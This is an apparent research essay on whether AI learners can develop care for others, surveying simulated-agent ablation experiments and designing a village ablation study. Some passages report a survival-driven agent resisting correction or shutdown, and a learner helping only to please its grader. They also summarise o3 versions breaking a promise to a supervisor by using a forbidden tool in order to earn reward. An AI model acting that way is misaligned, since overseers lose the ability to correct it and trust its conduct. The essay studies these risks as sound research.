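Children who have hardly moved since birth would be a natural test of whether social instincts need movement to form. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, and many of them have normal intelligence and learn to talk. A learner therefore probably doesn't need to move itself around to understand people. But learning to talk doesn't show that a child has learned to care about others, and these children can usually still look around, feel touch and go where their parents carry them. Severe cerebral palsy is a worse test because the brain injury that limits movement may also affect social behavior directly.

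*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) reviews studies of people born without hands. These people understood and remembered other people's hand actions normally, and when they watched a hand reach for something, they looked at its target before it arrived. In one study, however, their short-term memory for actions was worse. So a person can understand an action without ever having been able to perform it. Ostarek and Bottini caution that these people may rely on vision instead, which would leave open whether a learner needs some bodily experience of the world.

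The same people show that companions needn't have identical bodies. People born without a limb also feel distress at pictures of injuries to that limb, and *Pain suffering and the self* takes this as a sign that thinking about someone's experience can cause distress without a matching sensation. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia gives the example of a dog that has hurt its tail, which people sympathize with even though they have no tails.

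The result is similar for faces. People with Moebius syndrome can read expressions they cannot make. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* tested eleven of them on five difficult tasks. Eight did worse than the comparison group on at least one task, but three did as well on all five. The eight may have done worse for other reasons, since the syndrome often affects vision and the comparison group was young and highly educated. Judging by diagnoses, most people with the syndrome have ordinary social lives. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* puts the share with autistic-like behavior at no more than 5 percent.

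Monkeys raised with dogs are the most extreme case of mismatched bodies, and they became more responsive than monkeys raised with dummies. But all these learners had much in common with their companions, including eyes, warmth and a dislike of injury. An AGI with no body would differ from people much more than a monkey differs from a dog.

### Simulated fish that prefer their own group

Raymond Engeszer and colleagues found in 2004 that young zebrafish prefer the company of fish with the coloring they grew up around, whatever their own coloring. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised artificial fish in a simulated version of that experiment. Four orange fish lived in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another. Each fish saw through a small forward-facing camera and could swim forward or turn.

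The fish had no social drive. Their only reward was for surprise:

> reward = difference between what the fish predicted it would see next and what it saw

After a million steps of training, McGraw and colleagues switched off learning and let each fish choose between an orange group and a blue group. On average, the fish spent 85.9 percent of their time near the familiar color, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Five fish exceeded 90 percent and the other three ranged from 55 to 63 percent, even though all eight had the same design and training. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, the fish separated by color.

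Curiosity produced this preference because the other fish were the least predictable things in an otherwise empty cup. A fish that kept learning would presumably lose interest in its companions and swim to the strangers, and McGraw and colleagues stress that learning has to stop for the preference to last. This is the kind of lock-in Byrnes discusses, and here the social preference depends on it.

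The experiment shows that a simulated body with a viewpoint and simple movements is enough for a preference for familiar company to form, at least with this learning rule and a learning period that ends. No fish was hungry, hurt or held, so needs and touch aren't necessary for that outcome. McGraw and colleagues did not try removing the body, for example by training a fish on recordings from another fish's camera, so whether moving matters remains unknown. Their criterion also doesn't measure kindness, since a fish that stays near its own color doesn't help anyone. An AGI designer might well want to prevent a strong preference for one's own group.

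### The case for a vulnerable body

Those fish could not die. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can suffer damage, with internal conditions the robot has to keep within safe limits, so that events would matter to it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, with Damasio among them, extend this into an argument that vulnerability can lead an agent to care about others:

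1. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and even the process by which it makes decisions.
2. Unless it keeps making an effort, it drifts toward states from which it can never recover.
3. It therefore needs a drive to maintain itself.
4. In an unpredictable world, the best long-term way to do this is to keep many options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the technical term "empowerment" for this kind of control over the future.
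5. Other agents can open up options or close them off, so it pays to keep them in good condition.
6. An agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary around itself. It can come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself and look after them accordingly.

The first two premises are true of anything with a physical body, and programmers can make them true in a simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest blurring an agent's vision when its energy runs low, weakening its joints with wear, or letting stress disturb its decisions. Death is harder to simulate, because resets undo it, and an agent that knew it had backups might not regard any damage as final.

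The third premise commits the Detached Lever Fallacy. Fragility alone doesn't give a machine a drive to survive, just as it doesn't give one to a wine glass. That drive has to come from the machine's designers or its training.

In a world without chance, the fourth premise has a simple mathematical form:

> empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can bring about)

Suppose an agent can reach 8 rooms alone, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment, and 32 rooms with a helper who opens doors, which gives it 5. The helper adds 2 bits, so the agent has a reason to keep the helper well. If the agent learns to open the doors itself, it has 5 bits without help and loses that reason. If the helper can also lock it in, the agent may do better to get rid of the helper. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect cooperation to prevail when agents depend heavily on each other over a long time.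 That is plausible among equals, but the dangerous case is an AGI that no longer depends on people, and the fifth premise gives such an agent no reason to care about them.

The sixth premise is meant to fill this gap, since a partner who has become part of the self would matter even when useless. But the evidence that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite for it counts partly against them, because the designers of the simulations had built in the concern for others. In one set of simulations, vulnerable agents that could see a partner's need did not help unless that need also entered their own drive. In another, an agent gave up some of its freedom so that a simulated pet could move about, but only when the pet's states were among those the agent was trying to keep varied.

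Vulnerability is not sufficient for care. Every animal can be injured and die, yet many, including sharks, solitary spiders and human sociopaths, show little concern for others. Vulnerability may still be useful alongside a social drive, because a learner can use its own bad experiences to understand other people's.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to survive might resist correction or shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. But shared priorities can also cause conflict, as when two people want the last seat in a lifeboat. They argue more convincingly that an agent that has experienced permanent losses might become cautious about causing them. However, it would learn to avoid losses that limit its own future options, and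 a stranger's death might barely affect those.

A designer could try to give a learner needs without giving it a general fear of death. The learner might have an energy store that a companion can refill. Running low would make the learner slow and uncomfortable but would never destroy it. It would know from experience what it is like to go without and to have somebody help. Shutdown would not register as a shortage, although a learner that cared about anything in the future could still find reasons to avoid it.

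## Ablation experiments already run on artificial agents

Researchers have built simulated agents with an energy store that a companion can refill, and have removed parts of them to find out what makes them help each other. An ablation can change either the learner or its environment. If a girl comforts her little brother whenever he cries, for example, an experimenter could deaden her reaction to crying to learn what she needs internally, or keep her from ever hearing him cry to learn what she needs from her surroundings. Designers who want to know what a developmental environment must contain need experiments on the surroundings, but the clearest experiments on helping mostly alter the learner.

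### Sharing food with a hungry partner

When a mesh separates two capuchin monkeys and only one has food, the one with food will often let the other have some. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulates this situation with two agents. The Possessor has food and at each step can either eat or pass some to the Partner. The Partner can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. If either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

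The Possessor learns by reinforcement. Its reward depends on its drive, a number that measures how badly off its body is:

> reward = β × (drive before the step − drive after it)

The constant β only sets the scale. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, so the agent gains by relieving hunger and loses by becoming hungry.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor and trained each one 20 times. In two of them they used homeostatic coupling, which makes the Partner's need part of the Possessor's own:

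> combined drive = Possessor's drive + *w* × Partner's drive

They set the weight *w* to 0.5.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy? | Coupled to it? | Passes food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | rarely |
| cognitive | yes | no | rarely |
| affective | no | yes | often, even to a Partner that isn't hungry |
| full | yes | yes | mainly when the Partner is hungry |

Coupling led the Possessor to share, but seeing the Partner's need did not. Seeing the need was still useful to a coupled Possessor, which could then save its help for when the Partner was hungry.

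### One step of the choice

A simplified calculation for a single step shows why the weight matters. Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, it stays fed and the Partner stays hungry. If it passes, the Partner is fed, but the Possessor has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry. The expected combined drives after the step are

> eat: 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.55
> pass: (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.0) + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.37

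Lower values are better, so the Possessor should pass. Passing is certain to relieve the Partner's hunger, which the Possessor weights by *w*, and has a 0.1 probability of leaving the Possessor equally hungry. Passing is therefore better when *w* is above 0.1. Without coupling, *w* is zero and eating is better, no matter how clearly the Possessor sees that the Partner is hungry.

If both agents are hungry, the Possessor would feed the Partner first only if it gave the Partner's hunger a weight above 1, which means caring about it more than its own. By the same calculation, a fed Possessor with a weight of 0.5 should pass the food whenever the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds about one in nine, which is why a coupled agent that can't see its Partner gives away so much food.

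This simplification considers only one step. The agents learn to maximize reward over many steps, and an agent that becomes hungry after passing can eat on the next step. A trained agent might therefore share at a weight below 0.1, but Yoshida and Man tested only 0.5.

They also point out that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that cares only about its own energy. The Partner can never return the favor, so the uncoupled agents had no reason to share. The Partner's starvation does end the episode for both agents, but this probably doesn't matter to a selfish Possessor, because an agent earns no further reward while it stays fed. The cognitive condition's failure therefore follows almost mathematically from the task.

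A larger task gave selfish agents a better reason to help. Both agents could move around a two-dimensional field, pick up food, and eat it or give it away. An agent that ran too low on energy or had a rare accident could not move until the other fed it. Each agent might need the other later, yet the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help. This counts against the hope of Christov-Moore and colleagues that vulnerable agents will look after each other because they benefit from it, although accidents may have been too rare for the agents to learn this benefit easily.

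### Learning to read a partner's hunger

In those experiments, the simulation supplied the Partner's exact energy level, as it did in an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). Animals have to work out each other's needs from faces, voices and behavior, so the 2025 paper gives each agent an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from the agent's energy. Both agents have the same network, much as members of a species have similar faces.

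The Possessor learns to infer its own energy from its own expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression and couples itself to the resulting estimate. Byrnes proposes something similar for people, whose predictors learn from their own feelings and then respond to other people's. But the Possessor can observe its own expression, which a baby can't do without a mirror or a parent who imitates its expressions. The method requires both agents to express hunger in the same way, so an AGI could not use it to read people unless its own expressions were like theirs.

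To test the decoder, Yoshida and Man left it untrained in some runs. The agents lived in a row of five positions, where the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. In the cognitive and full conditions it could also observe the Partner's expression, either directly or after decoding. The table gives the average number of steps before either agent's energy left the safe range:

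| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| cognitive, direct | 356 | 368 |
| cognitive, decoded | 342 | 295 |
| affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| full, direct | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| full, decoded | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Training the decoder made a large difference in the full condition, but in the affective condition the difference could be due to chance. Surprisingly, coupled agents with an untrained decoder still did much better than uncoupled ones. An untrained decoder turns the Partner's expression into a number that varies with the Partner's energy, so agents that tried to reduce that number may sometimes have ended up feeding the Partner. This advantage did not appear in the simpler food-sharing task, and Yoshida and Man leave the question open.

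### What these agents did not have to develop

The programmers set the coupling weight before training and never changed it. The agents learned how to satisfy a social drive and, with the decoder, what should trigger it, but the drive itself did not form through experience. The results therefore show that this learner needs something like a social drive, the instinct half of Byrnes's formula.

The experiments also provide some evidence about what the environment must contain, because the food-sharing environment contains so little. The Partner never responds to the Possessor, shares attention with it, approves of it, competes with it or forgives it. A learner with a built-in drive can evidently learn to pass food without these interactions. But passing food is an easy criterion to meet, and the Possessor had no way to ignore the Partner's hunger. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward can make people look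 away from suffering, and an agent that could switch off its view of the Partner might likewise learn to do so.

The display of the Partner's need is the closest thing in the experiment to an environmental component. Like one of Yudkowsky's detached levers, it affected only agents with a drive that responded to it.

### Sanyal's lesions

It is hard to trace why a trained neural network chooses one action over another. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a small controller that runs on hand-written rules and doesn't learn. The controller predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the ones that leave its own internal state in the best condition. Its distress includes the partner's:

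> distress = own energy shortfall + λ × partner's energy shortfall

In the simplest task, the agent has one item of food. Its energy is 0.55 and its partner's is 0.20. It eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is higher. This threshold is much higher than the 0.1 in the worked example, probably because Sanyal's agent also needs the food. If it passes the food, it ends with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

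In a longer task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor, carry it past a hazard and give it to its partner at the other end. Sanyal applied three lesions to coupled agents in both tasks:

| Lesion | What changes | Does the agent help? |
|---|---|---|
| sham | nothing that should matter | yes |
| coupling-off | the partner's need no longer affects the agent's distress | no |
| shuffled-partner | the agent's distress depends on a wrong value for the partner's energy | no |

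The shuffled-partner lesion works somewhat like a yoked control. The agent still receives a signal that could cause distress, but the signal doesn't match the partner's need. Helping therefore depended on accurate information about that need, and an extra source of distress was not enough. Sanyal ran each condition under 64 settings, but the simulation contains no chance events and the results were identical, so each set of 64 runs amounts to a single run.

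The most useful result for designing an environment comes from varying how fast the agents use energy and how much they get from food. Sanyal tested coupling strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the corridor. The agent helped at every strength from 0.25 up when energy demands were low, but at none when they were medium or high. An experimenter who tested only medium or high demands would wrongly conclude that coupling has no effect. Likewise, if an artificial learner never helps, its designers should check whether it had enough energy to help before they change its drives.

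Sanyal argues that the agent does not have a disguised reward for its partner's welfare, because the partner's need affects only the agent's internal state and the agent scores only that state. This distinction seems thin, because the score includes the combined distress, so the partner's hunger lowers it directly. Sanyal also acknowledges that when λ is zero, nothing connects the partner's state to the agent's choice. The uncoupled agent's indifference is therefore built in, and does not rule out that a richer agent could come to help through observation.

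### Removing the ingredients of imitation

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, is a better model of how to test several components, although it measured imitation instead of care. Its agents were trained in a simulated landscape with colored spheres. An agent gains a point for each sphere it visits in the right order and loses one for each mistake. With five spheres, it has a 1 in 12 chance of guessing a correct order at the start. A scripted expert knows the order, so the agent can follow the expert and remember the route after the expert leaves.

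To measure this, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared the agent's score when alone with its score in two other conditions, one in which the expert stayed throughout and one in which it left halfway:

> transmission = ½ × (score with expert − score alone) / expert's score + ½ × (score when expert leaves − score alone) / expert's score

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but forgets the route scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route scores about 1.

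They identified five ingredients, removed them in turn and trained each version from ten random starting points:

| Ingredient | Where it belongs | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| memory | learner | the agent scored nothing |
| attention loss, a penalty for misjudging where the expert is | learner | the agent treated the expert as background noise |
| an expert | environment | the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
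| expert dropout, in which the expert comes and goes | environment | the agent followed but did not remember |
| varied tasks that get harder as the agent improves | environment | the agent did much worse in complex worlds |

The attention loss trains the agent to keep track of its companion, whereas the joint-attention bonus in the stag hunt rewards agents for attending to the same things.

Bhoopchand and colleagues call the five ingredients a minimal sufficient starter kit for their task, and say that a smaller kit might work elsewhere. Even within the task, which ingredients are needed depends on the criterion. In a small, empty world, agents learned to imitate without training on increasingly difficult tasks. Removing the expert also removed dropout and made the attention loss useless, so that test can't isolate the expert's contribution.

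The expert's importance also changed during training. In the small world, agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and finally to find the right order by trial and error. By then they did well with or without the expert, and their transmission score fell back toward zero. Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment. In Gottlieb's terms, the expert induced the skill but did not maintain it. A researcher who removed the expert only at the end of training could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it had never mattered.

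An agent can also do without a companion if it already has enough information. The 2022 preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that if an agent can see everything relevant to its reward and learns separately about each possible situation, an expert's behavior gives it no new information, so it has no reason to learn from the expert. Similarly, if designers label everyone's feelings for a learner, the labels might keep it from learning to watch faces.

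When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the trained agent copied it and kept following it after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were nearly always right, and suggest including unreliable ones. An agent that learned social habits the same way could copy cruel behavior as readily as kind behavior.

### Experiments that change the surroundings

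No published experiment appears to have removed several of the six components from an artificial agent's upbringing, separately and together, and then tested whether the agent cared about others. The closest experiments measure skill, prediction, language or the agent's own survival.

Kovač and colleagues removed a partner from a two-person task. One player pushes a marble across a room, and the other pushes it into a machine that makes apples. Some agents learned the second role with a partner, while others learned it alone with the marble already in place. All of them then had to learn the first role. The agents that had trained alone learned it slightly faster, probably because the others had got into the habit of waiting. The difference disappeared when both groups had also practiced six other cooperative tasks. Training with a partner therefore didn't teach these agents to see the task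 from the partner's side.

In another experiment, Kovač and colleagues made the early lessons easier without changing the learner. A scripted character gave hints about a hidden apple only after the agent had made eye contact and asked for help. Agents that began with simpler versions of this exchange eventually solved the task, while agents that faced the full version from the start did not. Kovač and colleagues contrast this with the usual remedy of giving the learner a bonus for exploring. If either change is enough, an ablation could make easier early lessons look essential when a learner with an exploration bonus would not need them. *Less is More* (2025) similarly reports that a robot learned to point sooner when its caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and gradually became stricter.

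*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) varied how often a caregiver responded to a simulated infant. The infant had no social drive and explored whatever it was uncertain about. If it pointed at a ball or at the caregiver, the caregiver might start a game, such as rolling the ball to it. The caregiver was willing to respond in 1 to 99 percent of episodes, depending on the training run. Infants with highly responsive caregivers became better at predicting how the balls and the caregiver would move in complicated situations. They were only slightly worse at predicting these movements in the experiences of infants with unresponsive caregivers.

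The experiment changes the environment and keeps the learner the same, as a test of the six components should. But a caregiver who rarely responds also rarely moves the balls, so the infant sees less activity overall. A yoked control, in which the caregiver moves the balls just as often but regardless of what the infant does, would separate the effect of contingency from that of extra activity. We also can't tell from the infant's predictions whether it would act to benefit the caregiver.

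*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) tested contingency and affective feedback separately on small language models. The models first learned from speech addressed to children, then practiced producing sentences and received rewards based on how real caregivers tend to respond to such sentences. Rewarding sentences that would get a warm response made the models' grammar slightly worse, and so did rewarding sentences that would get a reply on the same topic. Caregivers may often stay on topic because they are rephrasing a child's mistake, in which case the reward would have encouraged mistakes.

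The same rewards had different effects on other outcomes. Warmth led to longer sentences, and replies on the same topic led the models to use more words with concrete content. Liu and colleagues added each kind of feedback separately, so their results can't show whether warmth and contingency work differently together, as findings from the St Petersburg orphanages suggest they might.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, come closest to varying several components in one agent. Their simulated agent has a body that wears out, and it learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. They separately changed the condition of its body, its history with partners, the influence that agent and partner had on each other, and whether damage lasted. When they reset the body, the agent's words still influenced its partner but no longer affected how long the agent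 would survive. An agent in this environment benefits from learning what makes others care about it, but the experiment doesn't test whether the agent cares about others.

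## How to design an ablation study of the six components

Researchers already have the methods to test all six components in one study. An experimenter could simulate a village where young agents live with adults and each other, gather food to keep up their energy, and occasionally have accidents. The aim would be to find out which parts of village life these agents need to become helpful.

### The learner and the test

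An arm of the study is a group of learners with the same upbringing. Learners in every arm need the same network design, learning rule and length of training. In all arms but one, the experimenter also gives them two drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, at fixed strengths, because no upbringing can bring out a response that the learner lacks. Learners in the remaining arm grow up in the full village with both drives switched off. If they do just as well on the test as learners raised in the full village with the drives on, the test isn't measuring social motivation.

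In the test, a stranger lies trapped under a branch, and the learner can free it only by giving up food that the learner wants. Nobody is watching, and the stranger will never return the favor. The stranger's body, its cry and the tool that moves the branch are new to the learner, so it can't pass just by repeating a habit from the village. The learner passes if it frees the stranger in at least eight out of ten episodes.

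Two checks rule out simpler explanations. In some episodes the stranger is sitting comfortably, and a learner fails if it gives up its food anyway, because it is helping indiscriminately. In others the branch has fallen on the learner's own food. If the learner can't move the branch even to get its own food, it lacks the skill, whatever its motives.

The learner must also gain nothing else from helping during the test, because training can strengthen behavior that nobody meant to reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with someone else's suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

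Soubki and colleagues show that such changes obey the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can read off the behavior itself, it reduces to

> change in the trait's average level = covariance of *ω* and *s*

where *s* is how much of the trait a piece of behavior contains and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes that behavior's probability. If half of a learner's episodes include helping, and a training step makes those episodes 10 percent more likely and the others 10 percent less likely, helping rises from 50 to 55 percent. The formula has no term for why the helpful episodes earned more. If accidents in the village usually happened near berry bushes, learners that went to the victims would also eat better, and helping could spread among learners that were indifferent to the victims.

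### Replacing a component without reducing experience

Deleting the other young agents from the village would remove peers, but also most of the movement, noise and surprise in a learner's day. A matched replacement takes away the feature in question and leaves about as much going on:

| Component | Replacement |
|---|---|
| responsive agents | villagers repeat actions recorded in another learner's village |
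| joint attention | villagers look at things just as often, but never show that they have noticed where the learner is looking |
| affective feedback | villagers smile and cry just as often, but at shuffled times |
| peers | young companions respond and play, but always give way |
| harm and repair | accidents are just as common, but other villagers cause them and put them right |
| body | energy and pain signals come from a recording of another learner |

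The experimenter must be able to switch each component separately, which takes care because the components overlap. For example, a villager who comforts a crying learner is both being responsive and giving affective feedback. One solution is to assign each component its own channel, so that the first replacement affects what villagers do, the second where they look, and the third what their faces and voices express.

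The body is the hardest component to match. Replacing the learner's pain with recorded pain removes only the link between its acts and its feelings, because its predictors can still learn from the recording. To remove the feelings, the experimenter would have to hold energy and pain constant, which would also reduce the learner's experience. A learner might pass one of these experiments and fail the other.

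Before testing any learner, the experimenter should check that the replacements worked. The contingency of the villagers' actions should be close to zero in the first arm and unchanged in the arm with shuffled expressions. The number of actions, looks and cries should be about the same in every arm.

The recording software could itself affect the results, for example by slightly delaying the villagers' responses. A sham removal tests for this by passing the responses through the same software, with the same delay, but giving each learner the responses meant for it. These learners should do as well as those in the ordinary village, as Sanyal's agents did after a sham lesion.

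After the test, the experimenter makes two copies of the learner as it was saved at the end of its upbringing, which would be impossible with a monkey. They then restore the missing component for one copy and continue the other without it for equally long. If only the first copy starts to help, restoring the component caused the change. If both do, the learner just needed more time. If neither does, a critical period may have closed, or the learner may have acquired habits that prevent it from helping.

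The experimenter can also take the component away from learners that have already passed. If they later stop helping, the component maintains the behavior.

### How many learners to raise

Suppose 80 percent of learners pass after growing up in the full village, and the experimenter wants to notice if removing a component lowers that to 50 percent. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a study, and 80 percent is a common target. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of learners in each arm is

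> *n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.8, *p*₂ is 0.5 and *p* is their average, 0.65. The answer is 39. One arm with the full village and six with one component missing therefore need 273 learners, and the sham and drives-off arms add 39 each.

Smaller effects require many more learners. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes nearly 300 per arm. Making six comparisons also increases the chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate among them raises the requirement for the larger effect to about 60 learners per arm, or 420 across the seven arms.

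If the experimenter removes one component at a time, two components that can substitute for each other will both look unnecessary, as described earlier. A full factorial design avoids this problem by testing every combination. Six components, each present or absent, make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so two learners in each make 128. This is less than half the 273 learners needed when removing one component at a time, because every learner contributes to all six comparisons. To measure the effect of peers, for instance, the experimenter compares the 64 learners that had them with the 64 that didn't. If peers raise the pass rate from 50 to 80 percent on average, the study has about a 95 percent chance of detecting the effect.

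But the average covers many villages, including some that lack almost every component. If a learner needs all six components, only one of the 64 combinations works. Each component then raises the pass rate by an average of only 3 percentage points, and at most two of the 128 learners pass. Removing components one at a time from the full village would easily reveal all six effects. The average can also mislead when components substitute for each other. If either of two components is enough, each adds 50 points on average, although removing either one alone from the full village would do no harm.

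Interactions, in which one component's effect depends on whether another is present, would show which components can substitute for each other. Estimating an interaction means comparing four groups of 32 learners, so the estimate is much noisier than that of an average effect. With 128 learners, the experimenter would detect a 30-point interaction less than half the time.

A half fraction saves more by using only 32 of the combinations, such as those with an even number of components missing. Each component is still present in half of them, and the four arrangements of each pair still occur equally often. But any five components then determine the sixth, so the experimenter can't distinguish the effect of peers, for example, from a joint effect of the other five. This matters if many components must be present together, but hardly at all if they act alone or in pairs. The half with an even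 number missing includes the full village but none of the six villages that lack exactly one component. Those are all in the other half, which omits the full village, so no learner there will pass if learners need everything.

| Design | Combinations | Learners in each | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one removal at a time | 7 | 39 | 273 | substitutes look unnecessary |
| the same, then one joint removal | 8 | 39 | 312 | leaves open which components are substitutes |
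| full factorial | 64 | 2 | 128 | averages can mislead |
| half fraction | 32 | 2 | 64 | mixes up single and joint effects |

The second design seems the best place to start. After the single removals, the experimenter raises one more group without any of the components that seemed dispensable. If these learners do as well as the rest, a designer can leave out all of those components. If they do worse, at least two of the omitted components can probably substitute for each other, and a small factorial experiment on the omitted components can identify which ones.

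### Why the training run is the unit

Testing the same learner 1,000 times takes much less computation than raising 1,000 learners, but the results mostly describe that one learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs that trained a simulated animal to run. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events. When split into two groups of five, they showed a statistically significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same method.

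Upbringings that look identical can also produce very different characters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own rewards in 60 training runs, with the same prompts in the same order. All 60 models differed somewhat. Some professed love for the universe, others were loyal to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Letting a model reward itself probably exaggerates such differences, but the simulated fish that grew up in identical cups also varied a good deal.

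If *m* learners take *k* tests each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two tests of the same learner, the results are worth about

> *m* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, ten tests on each of 39 learners are worth about 71. Giving each learner 1,000 tests raises that only to 78, and a single learner that takes 1,000 tests is worth two.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for comparing two algorithms, and warns that the usual formulas become inaccurate when the data violate their assumptions. A pilot study can give a rough idea of how much the learners vary. The experimenter should also publish every learner's score, because reporting only average or best results hides the range of behavior that learning can produce (*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, 2026). An average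 helping rate of 50 percent could mean that every learner helps half the time, or that half of them always help and the other half never do, which would worry a designer far more.

Chance events can also differ between arms unintentionally. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when a whole simulation draws on a single stream of random numbers, a larger network uses more of them at the start, which changes every later draw. In the village, companions that always give way might use fewer random numbers than real peers, and the berries would then grow in different places. Separate streams for the learner, the companions and the landscape prevent this, so learner 17 can start with the same network and the same berries in every arm.

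### The limits of lesions

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting, and a few hundred transistors affected only some of the games.

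The chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't, so a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs is not dedicated to that game. The result correctly identifies what each game requires on that chip, but it is a poor guide to what the parts do or which of them a fourth game would need.

Likewise, if learners without joint attention stop helping, joint attention might only have been teaching them where to look. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The experimenter can follow this advice by adding narrower tests that separately measure whether the learner notices the stranger, whether it recognizes distress, and whether it will give up food for a companion whose distress is obvious.

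They also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known. Before the real study, a colleague could write a simulated learner with a secret rule, such as "help only after growing up with peers and either faces or voices", and see whether the experimenter can recover the rule from the results. If the experimenter can't, the design won't work on real learners either.

Unlike the processor, a learner can adapt to an ablation. One that grows up with shuffled facial expressions might learn to rely on how villagers move, and pass the test without reading faces. That would show that this learner didn't need meaningful expressions, but not that ordinary learners don't use them. To find out whether they do, the experimenter would hide villagers' faces from ordinary learners during the test.

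Results from a small agent in a toy village may not hold for an AGI. A model that has read millions of stories about apologies may need less practice at repair, and these stories could substitute for several components at once. The model could also work out that it was in an experiment, which no toy agent can. Repeating the study with learners of several sizes would show whether a component becomes more or less important as ability grows. But a trend across small learners might not continue, so designers would still need to test the capable system itself.

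### Caring or pleasing the grader

A capable learner might realize that the experimenter scores the test and keeps only the learners that pass. It could then help strangers just to pass, and it would behave exactly like a learner that cares about them as long as the experimenter rewards helping.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse.

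Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and found that it could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise:

| Version of the model | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn reward. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary by the same researchers, explains, a single copy would not have been enough. A model that has read that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too, or only because it has the style in mind. With two copies and two authorities that disagree, the researchers could measure a "grader gap":

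> grader gap = rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't − rate when the grader doesn't want it and the other authority does

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

In the village, the stranger's welfare can take the place of the other authority. Say the learner can treat an injured stranger with a red or a blue plant. One copy of the learner comes to believe that the grader gives points for blue but that only red heals. The other comes to believe the reverse. The gap is the share of strangers who get blue from the first copy minus the share who get blue from the second:

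| What the learner does | First copy | Second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleases the grader | blue | red | +1 |
| does what helps the stranger | red | blue | −1 |
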